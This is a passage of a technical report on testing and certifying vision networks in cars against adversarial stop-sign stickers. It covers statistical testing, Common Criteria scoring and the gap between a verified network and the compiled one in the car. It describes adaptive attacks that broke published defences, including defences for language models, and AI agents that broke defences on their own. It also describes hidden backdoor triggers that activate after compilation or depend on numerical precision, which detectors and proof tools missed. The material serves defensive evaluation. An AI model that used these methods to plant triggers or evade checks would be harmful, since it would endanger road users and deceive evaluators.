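Let x be one configuration, meaning a sticker design and position together with the light and the car's place in the lane. Let p(x) be the share of test runs that use x, and f(x) the probability that the car runs the sign in that configuration. Then

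> average failure rate = sum of p(x) × f(x) over all x
>
> worst case = largest f(x) that the attacker can reach

Random testing estimates the average probability of failure across configurations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that an adversary who knows each configuration's failure probability and wants a failure in as few attempts as possible would repeat the configuration with the highest probability.

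If one configuration in a million makes the car run the sign, 3,000 random approaches have only a 0.3% chance of including it. The supplier will almost certainly report no failures, yet an attacker who finds that configuration can use it every time.

The average failure rate also limits the failure rate under some individual conditions. The average is at least p(x) × f(x) for any x, so if it is at most 0.1%, f(x) is at most 0.001 / p(x). If a low sun makes up 10% of the runs, the car fails in a low sun at most 1% of the time. For a configuration that makes up a millionth of the runs, the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability is never above 1. The 3,000 runs therefore limit the failure rate only for conditions that make up more than 0.1% of the test.

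Stickers that fool the car are likely to be very rare among random ones. The 0.15 m sticker with 675 colour values has 10^675 possible designs even if each value can take only ten levels. If one design in a trillion fooled the car, 10^663 designs would work, but the chance of finding one among 3,000 random stickers would be about three in a billion. A gradient search doesn't rely on drawing one at random.

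### Why more miles do not help

Uesato and colleagues note that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. In their example, one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so a carmaker would need at least 100 million test miles. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one per 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

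Simulation costs less than physical testing. If one in a million randomly chosen configurations causes a failure, the supplier needs three million runs for a 95% chance of finding one. At 30 seconds per run, that takes 25,000 hours on one computer, which a large company could afford. If no run failed, the supplier could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about one in a million configurations causes a failure, but an adaptive attacker would search for those rare configurations. Road miles are weaker evidence, because 300 million miles driven without encountering an adversarial sticker don't test how the system responds to one.

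*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that guarding against the worst case lowers ordinary accuracy and can require arbitrarily more training data. In some classes of problem, these drawbacks almost disappear if the designer tolerates errors on a small share of possible disturbances. That makes average-case robustness a sensible goal for rain, but an attacker would search for exactly the disturbances that the designer chose to tolerate.

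### What statistical tests do well

A representative sample is the right evidence about rain and glare, because they are not chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses. Repeated tests can also bound the success rate of one fixed attack. If a car stops on all 59 approaches to the same printed sticker, that sticker probably works less than 5% of the time. If the tester instead tries 59 random stickers once each, the same result bounds only the average success rate across stickers. Up to 5% of all the stickers that could have been drawn might still work every time, and an attacker would use one of those.

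Testers can find rare failures much faster with importance sampling than with plain random sampling. They test difficult scenes more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for this. For example, if a low sun occurs on 1% of approaches but in 50% of the test runs, each failure in a low sun counts as one-fiftieth of a failure, and each failure in other light counts as about two. Uesato and colleagues tried a similar approach on a simulated car that had to drive round tracks without hitting a wall. They found a failure after a median of 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Their method uses results from earlier, less reliable versions of the software to choose which cases to test, so it works only if the final version fails in similar ways.

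*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester keeps the 10% of scenes with the worst scores, generates new scenes close to them, and repeats. Six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 scenes per step and ten runs to generate each new scene, that takes about 50,000 runs instead of three million. If the search finds no failure, the result is still a statistical estimate and not a proof.

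*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two of these methods found failures in an automated truck's commercial software where random testing found none. In the test, a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position.

A tester can use the failures found by random testing as starting points for an attack. But the estimated failure probability applies only to the distribution chosen for the test. If random noise causes a failure once in ten million runs, a deliberate false signal may still succeed more often.

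### What a statistical audit certifies

The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA's audit scheme shows what statistics can certify. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) explains that the provider first defines the application domain by specifying how the data arise, the technical conditions such as camera settings, and how to draw a sample. The provider then sets a minimum performance based on the risk, and testing on an independent sample must show that the system exceeds it.

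In their example, the minimum accuracy is 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right does not pass, because a system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right, also 94%, passes because that probability falls to 3.2%, below the usual limit of 5%.

Such an average could hide failures on attacked signs, just as it could hide failures on whole classes of signs in the German trial audit. If one sign in a thousand carried an adversarial sticker, a detector that missed every one of those signs would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

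The scheme therefore assesses attacks separately, requiring an analysis of possible attacks and defences and a test with state-of-the-art attack algorithms. The certified accuracy applies to samples drawn by the stated rule. Evidence about attackers is limited by the quality of the search for attacks.

Schweighofer and colleagues also warn that every extra test is another chance to pass by luck. A car that stops on exactly 95% of approaches has about a 5% chance of completing a series of 59 approaches without a failure, but a 63% chance of doing so at least once in twenty series. A contract should count every series run on the same software version. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5% over twenty attempts, each series would need 117 approaches without a failure.

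### Defences that passed their designers' tests

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker. The nine were all the defences at the conference that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a proof, so they were not chosen for being weak.

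All seven defences made the gradient useless to an attacker. If a defence rounds pixel values, for instance, a tiny change to the image usually doesn't affect the output, so a PGD search has no gradient to follow. Harmful images still exist, and Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the gradient.

By 2020, nearly all designers of defences were testing against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke all 13 defences it examined. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have broken all 13, so the requirement "test with an adaptive attack" is too vague on its own.

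Even a careful search can miss a combination of changes that strengthens an attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) discusses a defence against attempts to reconstruct a network's training data. The defence's designers had tested two changes to the attack separately, and the defence withstood each, but it was more vulnerable to both together. An attack with ten yes-or-no options has 1,024 combinations, and changing one option at a time covers only ten of them.

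The pattern has continued outside image recognition. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

The evidence on object detectors is more mixed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, adaptive attacks bypassed several patch defences, but others held up fairly well. PAD was hardly affected, apparently because it uses a large, complex model that makes the gradient hard to follow. Athalye and colleagues warn about this situation, so a better search might still break PAD. It also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car. Two other defences detect properties that patches generally need in order to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network. An attacker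 who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch, which is a better reason to expect a defence to last than a gradient that is hard to follow.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search is failing because of its own weakness. For the stop sign, a tester can turn them into four checks:

- A search that may cover the whole sign should hide it from the detector nearly every time.
- A larger permitted area should never make the best attack less successful.
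- An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one who sees only the outputs.
- Random stickers should not succeed where the search has failed.

If any check fails, the tester should repair the search before reporting a result.

### What a supplier can claim

One working attack refutes a defence, so its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. The strongest possible claim is therefore a proof that covers every attack in a stated set. For object detectors, such proofs require limits on the size and number of patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared two certified defences with nine ordinary ones, using an attack not adapted to any of them. With one patch, the certified defences scored about 69 out of 100 on one detector, while the best ordinary defence scored 87. One certified defence also becomes exponentially slower as the number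 of patches grows, and profile A allows five patches.

Without a proof, the supplier can claim only that a particular search found no successful attack. In slides for a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues say that the purpose of an evaluation is to try to show that the defence is wrong, and fail. A claim for the stop sign could read:

> Between 1 and 12 March 2027, laboratory T searched for a printed pattern within attacker profile A that would make a car with software version V run the stop sign. The laboratory had full copies of the network and its defences, and used a gradient search and an evolutionary search for 100 hours on one graphics processor. The car stopped on all 59 approaches on dry asphalt with the most effective pattern the laboratory found.

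The 59 approaches limit the success of that one pattern. The description of the search lets a reader judge how likely it is that a better pattern exists, and IT security evaluators have a scale for rating such effort. Other common wordings claim too much or too little:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Resists 99.9% of attacks" | The percentage depends on which attacks the tester counted |
| "No failure in 300 million miles" | The miles may include no attacked sign |
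| "Tested against unseen attack images" | The images were not designed against this defence |
| "Tested with adaptive attacks" | Gives neither the method nor the effort |
| "No sticker within profile A can hide the sign" | Needs a proof |

The claim needs a date because the same effort achieves more as tools improve. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents could break 37% of real published defences on their own. *Claudini* (2026) used agents to invent algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It argues that every evaluation of a defence should include such an automated search. A carmaker could add one to the test method and record which AI model ran it. The laboratory should repeat the search after a major advance in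 these tools, because 100 hours of computing would then be a harder test.

### Contests and bounties

A contest brings in people whose ideas differ from the tester's. Brown and colleagues proposed a birds-and-bicycles contest in which attackers would have complete access to each defence and the organisers would publish successful attacks every week. A new defence would first have to withstand every earlier attack. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and a single confident mistake would disqualify a defence.

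Contests also show that an average can hide failures. In a contest described in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, people attacked 22 language models in 44 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, but every model failed at least once in every category. In the contest Nasr and colleagues held with over 500 participants, people succeeded in all the scenarios, whereas a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

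A successful entry that follows the rules shows that the car can be fooled, but an unclaimed prize is harder to interpret because perhaps nobody made a serious attempt. Suppose a sticker takes 200 hours to design, an hour of skilled work costs $100, and the chance of success is one in four. Someone working for the money would need a prize of at least $80,000 to break even, so a $5,000 prize could go unclaimed even if the car were easy to fool. The organiser should therefore publish the prize, the number of active participants, the hours they report and the number of designs they submit.

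For the stop sign, participants could submit designs as image files, and the laboratory could simulate them all and print the best few. Participants would need a copy of the network to match profile A, and that copy could help a real attacker. A carmaker can reduce this risk by admitting only vetted participants under contract, but fewer people will then take part, so a contest without a winner will be weaker evidence of robustness.

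## Borrowing evaluation methods from IT security

Two suppliers might each report that a laboratory found no sticker that makes their car run a stop sign. If one laboratory had ten days and the network's weights (its trained internal parameters), while the other had three months but no weights, it isn't obvious which result is stronger. IT security laboratories face the same problem with smartcards and operating systems, and handle it by scoring the effort an attack takes. The best-known scheme is Common Criteria, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408, with the evaluation method in ISO/IEC 18045.

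### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The developer first writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats and the security requirements. An independent laboratory then evaluates the product against it. The security target is specific to that product (atsec, 2024), so a carmaker could get a product certified against a security target that leaves out sticker attacks. Customers can prevent this with a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one type of product.

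The assurance level determines how thoroughly the laboratory checks the design, the development process and the tests. The most relevant part for attacks is the vulnerability analysis, which has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, according to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator searches only public information for known weaknesses. At higher levels, they also analyse the design documents. The evaluator then acts as an attacker and tries to exploit the weaknesses.

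If an attack succeeds, the evaluator scores its *attack potential* by adding up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; rising to 19 for over six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
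| Access | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

The easiest successful attack determines the verdict:

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential needed | The product resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No level |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
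| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

For example, a product that claims resistance to High attack potential fails if an attack rated at 21 points succeeds. Common Criteria states that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology, and nobody has calibrated them for sticker attacks on automotive perception.

### Rating the sticker attack

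Suppose an attacker has found a sticker that makes the car run a stop sign. The score depends on how they found it. The table compares three attackers, one who has the model's weights and two who don't. One of the two without the weights designs a sticker using a public detector, and it works on the car straight away. The other needs three months of trial and error with a rented car.

| Factor | With the weights | Without, works straight away | Without, after three months |
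|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16 (Moderate)** | **9 (Basic)** | **20 (High)** |

The weights count as sensitive information here, meaning only certain teams at the supplier can get them. Rating access requires interpretation, because in the methodology the term refers to access to the product, but this attacker touches only the sign. The table lists a few test drives as easy access and several weeks of them as moderate.

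The points measure how much an attack requires, so an attack that needs the model's weights scores seven points more than one that transfers straight away from another network. A car that only an attacker with the weights can fool is safer than one that anyone with a public detector can fool, although researchers usually treat the attacker with the weights as the stronger one. The class therefore depends heavily on whether stickers transfer from other networks. An attacker needs only one that does, though few did in the tests on commercial cars.

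The laboratory should still have the weights, because they save it months of work. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a set of draft rules from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides a precedent. It lets laboratories use "open samples", special versions of a card that make attacks easier to develop. The evaluator then scores the attack twice, once as performed with the open sample and once as a real attacker would have to perform it without one. The lower score normally counts. With the figures above, a sticker that takes three months to find without the weights would score 16, not 20.

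The laboratory can try to estimate the score with methods that don't need the weights. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists several, including the Square attack and the boundary attack. These methods change digital images, so the laboratory would have to adapt them to printed stickers.

An attack's rating also depends on the scoring table. ENISA scores developing an attack separately from repeating it on another product, then adds the two scores. Using the weights to develop the sticker would score 13 points: 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 4 for knowledge and 1 for equipment. Repeating the attack would score only 2, for a printer, because anyone can print the finished design and attach it within an hour. The total of 15 is below the Basic class in the smartcard table. The same attack is Moderate in one table and unrated in the other, so a contract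 has to specify the table as well as the class.

### What fake fingerprints have in common with altered signs

The closest existing model for physical attacks on sensors is the testing of biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers. In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake, such as a silicone finger, to the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the testing and reporting of defences against such attacks, and ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020) adapts this to Common Criteria.

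Testers group fakes into species. Fake fingerprints made in the same way from the same materials belong to one species, even if their ridge patterns differ. For each species, they report the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine. The highest of these error rates is the main measure of the system's performance.

For the stop sign, a species could be all stickers made with the same search method, material and layout. Suppose a tester drives 59 approaches with each of three species, and the car runs the sign 0, 1 and 18 times. The average failure rate is 11%, but it is 31% for the worst species, which an attacker would choose.

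The highest rate can also be misleading if the tester drives too few approaches. If a car's true failure rate is 5% for each of ten species, and the tester drives 20 approaches per species, there is a 54% chance that at least one species will have a measured rate of 15% or more. The tester should therefore retest the worst species with new prints before reporting its rate.

ISO/IEC 19989-3 states that these error rates provide no information about untested species of fake. It therefore requires separate penetration tests, in which the evaluator makes new fakes and varies known ones to look for weaknesses. A road-sign test likewise needs both the 59 approaches and the search for a more effective sticker.

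Laboratories could also share a set of test objects. BIO-iTC, a technical community for biometrics under Common Criteria, maintains a toolbox of common fakes for each biometric type, based on research papers and its members' experience. A similar set of stickers would make a useful minimum test for cars, as long as laboratories also designed new ones for each network.

Several things don't carry over from biometrics:

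- **The recipe.** A fake finger copies a real one, so the same recipe can work on many readers. A sticker's design may depend on the network, so its recipe has to include the search program and the network it ran on.
- **The conditions.** A finger touches the reader. A camera sees the sign from changing distances, in changing light, while the car is moving.
- **The correct response.** A reader can reject a suspicious finger and ask the person to try again. A car that rejects a suspicious sign still has to decide whether to stop.
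- **The scope.** ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) excludes the security of the overall system. A test limited to the sensor and its software would not show whether the car runs the sign.

The 2023 edition also introduced a measure that adds the rate of accepted fakes to the rate of rejected genuine users (described in Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*). This penalises a reader that blocks fakes by rejecting nearly everyone. A car needs separate limits on running altered signs and braking needlessly. Under a single limit of 6% on the sum, a supplier's car could run 6% of altered signs and never brake needlessly, or run 1% and brake needlessly on 5% of approaches.

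### Attempts to adapt these schemes to AI

The research institute Fraunhofer HHI, BSI and the association of German TÜV testing companies have held workshops on how to audit AI. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022), which followed the second workshop, proposes a "certification readiness matrix". Its rows are the stages of an AI system's life and the setting in which it operates, and its columns are seven aspects, including security, robustness and traceability. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no way to audit this yet) to 10 (fully auditable).

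In the matrix by Berghoff and colleagues, traceability and risk management scored highest because auditors can largely reuse existing methods. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability still needed the most work. Berghoff and colleagues stress that they set the scores by intuition. Each cell shows the highest score from ten workshop talks, so one medical application could raise a cell's score even if nobody could audit the same aspect in a car. The matrix shows where audit methods are missing, but it can't be used to rate a product.

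One of the talks proposed extending existing biometric schemes, including Common Criteria, to cover weaknesses of machine learning. Auditors would test resistance to adversarial examples and check whether the network relies on irrelevant features, such as the background. They would also consider model stealing, in which an attacker rebuilds the network, develops attacks on the copy and uses them on the original. This would give an attacker in the stop sign example another way to work without the supplier's weights.

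The conference slides *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) described BSI's plans for a modular catalogue of requirements, a set of audit tools and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. The guideline would be a natural place for an attack-potential table for road signs.

More recent work still doesn't specify how much effort the attack must involve. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) links the requirements of the EU's AI Act to specific checks and applies them to an automotive system. Its only method for assessing robustness to attacks is red teaming. The assessor examines "whether adversarial testing is conducted", which a supplier could satisfy with one afternoon of testing.

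Biometrics is further ahead in this area too. A working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which covers attacks that feed false data into a system, has its own method for rating attacks and bases the pass decision on that rating.

### Why a rating can expire

In ordinary software, a developer can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, and the laboratory can check the fix by repeating the attack. But if a supplier retrains a network to recognise a particular sticker, the same search may find another that works. The laboratory therefore has to run a new search, not just repeat the old attack, before it restores the rating.

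A successful sticker can also affect many cars at once. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, notes that smartcards often share secret keys, so the loss of one key can be catastrophic for a whole class of devices. Many newer devices have individual keys, which limits the damage to one device unless the attack scales. Cars running the same software share their weights, so they resemble smartcards with shared keys. The points don't account for how many cars an attack affects or how much harm it does.

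Similar products can make an attack easier. ENISA has a rule for "sibling products", which are on the market and share features with the product under test but have fewer protections. If an attacker could use a sibling instead of an open sample, the evaluator has to consider lowering the score. An older car with a similar detector could be a sibling, and so could a public network that the supplier started from.

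The score can also fall while the car stays exactly the same. The table starts with the sticker that scored 16 points with the weights:

| What changes after certification | Points | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | Moderate |
| Someone publishes a search program that a proficient person can use | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| An AI agent runs the search for a layman within a week | 9 | Basic |
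| The weights leak | 9 | Basic |
| Someone publishes the finished design | 1 | Basic |

The weights are in every car sold, so they could leak from a car as well as from the supplier. Extracting them might take specialised equipment and several experts, but only one group has to do it.

Common Criteria recognises that freely available tools can reduce the expertise an attack needs. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) raised this problem at a Common Criteria conference, and AI assistance makes it more urgent. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, lists AI agents as a new topic in rating the time an attack takes. In 2025, AI agents could already break some of the published defences in *AutoAdvExBench* on their own, so a carmaker should assume that expertise scores will keep falling. The certificate needs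 an expiry date and a list of events that trigger a new rating.

### Access for laboratories, and disagreements between them

A supplier may not want to hand its weights to an outside laboratory. Smartcard makers have similar secrets, which ENISA requires authorised laboratories to protect. Evaluators usually visit the developer's premises to review the most closely guarded information. A car laboratory could similarly run its search on the supplier's computers, provided the supplier can't see the stickers before the track test. The laboratory also needs a car with the final software and a way to record the detections.

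ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip at the highest level of vulnerability analysis to take about three person-months. Attacker profile A in the stop-sign requirement allows ten working days of preparation, so a search limited to that time would be a weak basis for claiming resistance to High attack potential.

Two laboratories can score the same sticker attack differently. If one considers the attacker proficient instead of expert, the score falls from 16 to 13. If another classifies the weights as critical instead of sensitive, the score rises to 20. The same attack could then be rated Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. For smartcards, the certification body decides if the laboratory and the developer can't agree on a score. A carmaker can avoid some of these disagreements by writing the scores for common cases into the contract.

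Two laboratories can also find different adversarial stickers. Suppose a car has a weakness that each laboratory has a 60% chance of finding. If they search independently, their results differ 48% of the time, and both miss the weakness 16% of the time. One successful attack by either laboratory should be enough for the car to fail the requirement. The carmaker can compare the laboratories by giving both a test network with known weaknesses.

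The Common Criteria standard ISO/IEC 15408-4 (2022) provides a framework for specifying repeatable and reproducible evaluation methods, but each field has to develop its own methods. Fingerprint readers have had their own guide, Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms*, since 2011. Fixing the effort in advance can also make evaluations more consistent. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task.

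O'Donoghue also suggests describing levels of software attack by what the evaluator does. At the low level, the evaluator uses public tools for a limited time. At the medium level, they adapt tools or write their own, and at the advanced level they spend significant time on deeper analysis. For stickers, the three levels could mean running published search programs, adapting them to the car's defences, and developing new search methods. Two laboratories would probably agree more easily on which of these an evaluator had done than on whether an attacker counts as an expert.

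### The resistance level for the stop sign

An attacker who uses everything profile A allows scores 16 points: 2 for ten working days, 6 for expertise, 7 for the weights and 1 for access. A car that withstands the search therefore resists attacks partway into the Moderate range, which ends at 19. Claiming only Enhanced-Basic, which ends at 13, would be safer.

Even this claim requires some judgement, because an attacker can trade one resource for another under the points system. An expert with a month and no weights scores only 11 but has more time than profile A allows. The laboratory must either explain why ten days with the weights are a harder test or also run the longer search.

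The carmaker can add these provisional entries to the requirement:

| Entry | Provisional value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance level | Enhanced-Basic: no printed pattern worth 13 points or fewer makes the car run the sign | Leaves a margin below the 16 points of profile A |
| Scoring table | The 2022 Common Criteria methodology, not the smartcard table | The two tables put the same sticker in different classes |
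| Successful attack | The car runs the sign at least once in 59 approaches | Matches the existing pass criterion |
| Score for the weights | 7 points while the supplier can show that access is restricted; otherwise 0 | A leak makes the attack cheaper |
| Species | One large sticker, several small pieces, and plain bars; the worst result decides | An average would hide a weakness |
| Laboratory | Independent; has the weights and a car with the final software | Saves months of searching |
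| Disagreements | Any confirmed successful attack counts; a named third party settles its score | The laboratories may find different stickers |
| Validity | 12 months; a new rating after a leak, a published attack on a similar network or a major advance in AI tools | The score can fall without any change to the car |

The existing test still determines whether the supplier has met the requirement. If a sticker rated at 16 points makes the car run the sign, the car fails, even though it might still qualify as Enhanced-Basic. The customer can use the rating to judge how serious the failure is, since a sticker that requires stolen model weights and an expert to make is less urgent than one that anyone can download and print.

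## Keeping the evidence valid after quantization, compilation and retraining

The network that runs in the car often differs from the one a laboratory tested. Engineers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers on a large graphics processor, then convert it for a smaller chip in the vehicle. After the sale, the carmaker may retrain it and send the new version to cars over the air. Each of these changes can alter the network's outputs and invalidate a test result or a proof.

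| Change | What happens to the network |
|---|---|
| Quantization | The chip stores and computes numbers with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32 |
| Compilation | A program translates the network into machine code, merging and reordering calculations to save time |
| Different chip | The same calculations run in another order or with other rounding |
| Pruning | Engineers remove weights that seem to matter little |
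| Fine-tuning | Training continues on new data and changes the weights |
| Over-the-air update | Any of these, perhaps along with a new tracker or planner |

### When rounding changes a decision

Suppose a network scores an image 2.03 for "stop" and 1.98 for "speed limit", and picks the class with the higher score. The supplier has proved that "stop" stays at least 0.05 ahead under every permitted change to the image. The version in the car stores its output scores in 8 bits, with 256 levels between −10 and 10, about 0.078 apart. Both scores round to 2.00, so if the software breaks ties by choosing the first class alphabetically, it outputs "speed limit".

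Rounding the final scores can make them equal but can't reverse their order. However, 8-bit networks usually round in earlier layers too. If those errors lower the "stop" score by 0.06 and raise the speed-limit score by the same amount, the scores become 1.97 and 2.04, which round to 2.00 and 2.08. The order has reversed, so the car reads the stop sign as a speed limit, even though the proof for the original network was correct.

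A margin prevents this. If no score can move by more than D between the proven network and the one in the car, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2D, so the proof still holds for the network in the car if it guarantees a gap larger than 2D. In the example, D is 0.06 from the earlier layers plus 0.039 from the final rounding, so the gap would have to exceed about 0.2.

### Proofs about an ideal network

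Computers also round 32-bit numbers, but most proof tools analyse an ideal network that computes exactly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first showed how to exploit this difference systematically. They used the proof tool MIPVerify to prove that no change within an L∞ limit would alter a small classifier's answer. They then darkened each image until the tool could only just prove this, and searched for a permitted change that would make the real network misclassify the image. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same calculations and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, with between 8 and 32 per implementation.

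Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the tool could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary images, using a certifier that limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual L2 limits of 0.141 to 0.3. Specially chosen images did produce false certificates, but only at limits of about 0.000002 or less. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at limits of up to 0.009. Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a normally trained 32-bit network, but a larger one at lower precision.

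Someone who controls the weights can make rounding error a serious problem. Murray added large constants to the same three networks. The constants almost cancelled out in exact arithmetic but caused large rounding errors on a real computer. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For one of them, the search then showed that at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a switch in a neural network that changes the network's behaviour depending on the computer's numerical precision. The switch calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They tested ten configurations of proof tools, and all ten missed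 a switch of this kind.

Another of their switches depended on the order of additions. With the same software library on a graphics processor, the network was right 98.11% of the time when it processed ten images at once, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time. The proof tools did catch this switch, but a test laboratory might not, because laboratories often process images in batches, while a car must process each frame as it arrives. A supplier has little reason to sabotage its own network, but it may have started from a public network that someone else had sabotaged.

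There are two ways to make such proofs hold for the network in the car. Murray calculates a limit on the rounding error for every image within the permitted change, and requires the gap between scores to be large enough that this error can't change the result. The check takes milliseconds per image, but the tests covered only simple networks, much smaller than a vehicle's detector. Jia and Rinard suggest proving the property for a quantized network. Such a network adds whole numbers, which give the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. This can make a new proof easier to keep valid, although quantization invalidates the old one.

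### Compilers that change answers

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how compilers merge steps. The original network computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiled one computes 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer may round them differently. In the paper's tests with three networks and three compilers, compilation changed the scores by less than a millionth and never changed the answer on 100 randomly chosen images.

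They then searched for images on which the two highest scores were almost equal. For 31 of 100 popular public models, they found pixel patterns that reliably changed the model's answer after compilation. These patterns consist of exact pixel values, which a printed sticker seen through a moving camera could hardly reproduce.

A manipulated network is a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that had no effect before compilation but worked nearly every time afterwards. Four detection methods found nothing unusual in the uncompiled networks. One version worked 99.79% of the time with one compiler on a graphics processor, but no better than chance in five other combinations of compiler and hardware, so a laboratory that tested only those five would have missed the trigger.

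Compilers also have ordinary bugs. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test that adds random noise to an image, runs both the original and the compiled network, and estimates how often their answers differ. With the limit on disagreement set at 0.1%, the test accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. A typical case took about 13,000 comparisons.

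Li and colleagues also reproduced a known bug in software that converts networks to run on Nvidia chips. The bug changed the network's answer on 0.5% of clean images but on 6.5% of noisy ones. In another experiment, altering the weights of one layer by 20% changed only one of 1,000 answers on clean images, yet the network failed the noise test on 16 of 30 images. A comparison on clean images can therefore make a faulty conversion look harmless. For the stop sign, the tester should compare the two versions on altered signs, where the scores are more likely to be close. The noise in this test is random, so passing it is no evidence of how the network handles the worst sticker.

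### Patches on quantized networks

Quantization can make a network look more robust than it is. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) explains that low precision weakens attacks based on small pixel changes because rounding disrupts the gradients the attacker follows. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had only hidden gradients in a similar way.

Patches rely less on fine differences in pixel values. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) designed digital patches for 32-bit classifiers and then tested them on quantized versions. The table gives the success rates of one type of patch.

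| Network | Images | 32 bits | 8 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Tiny (CIFAR-10) | 87.2% | 83.7% | 74.2% |
| Inception v3 | Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 89.1% | 60.1% | 50.7% |
| Swin-S | Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 91.8% | 62.1% | – |

Guesmi and colleagues conclude that quantized networks remain highly vulnerable to patches. In the last two rows, 8-bit arithmetic seems to have stopped about a third of the attacks, but this may only be because the patches were designed for the 32-bit network. An attacker with a copy of the 8-bit network would design new ones. A supplier could nevertheless cite these rows to argue that quantization protects against patches.

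Their comparison of gradients makes this more likely. The gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit networks had a similarity of only 0.28, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A patch designed with one network's gradients is therefore unlikely to be the best patch for the other.

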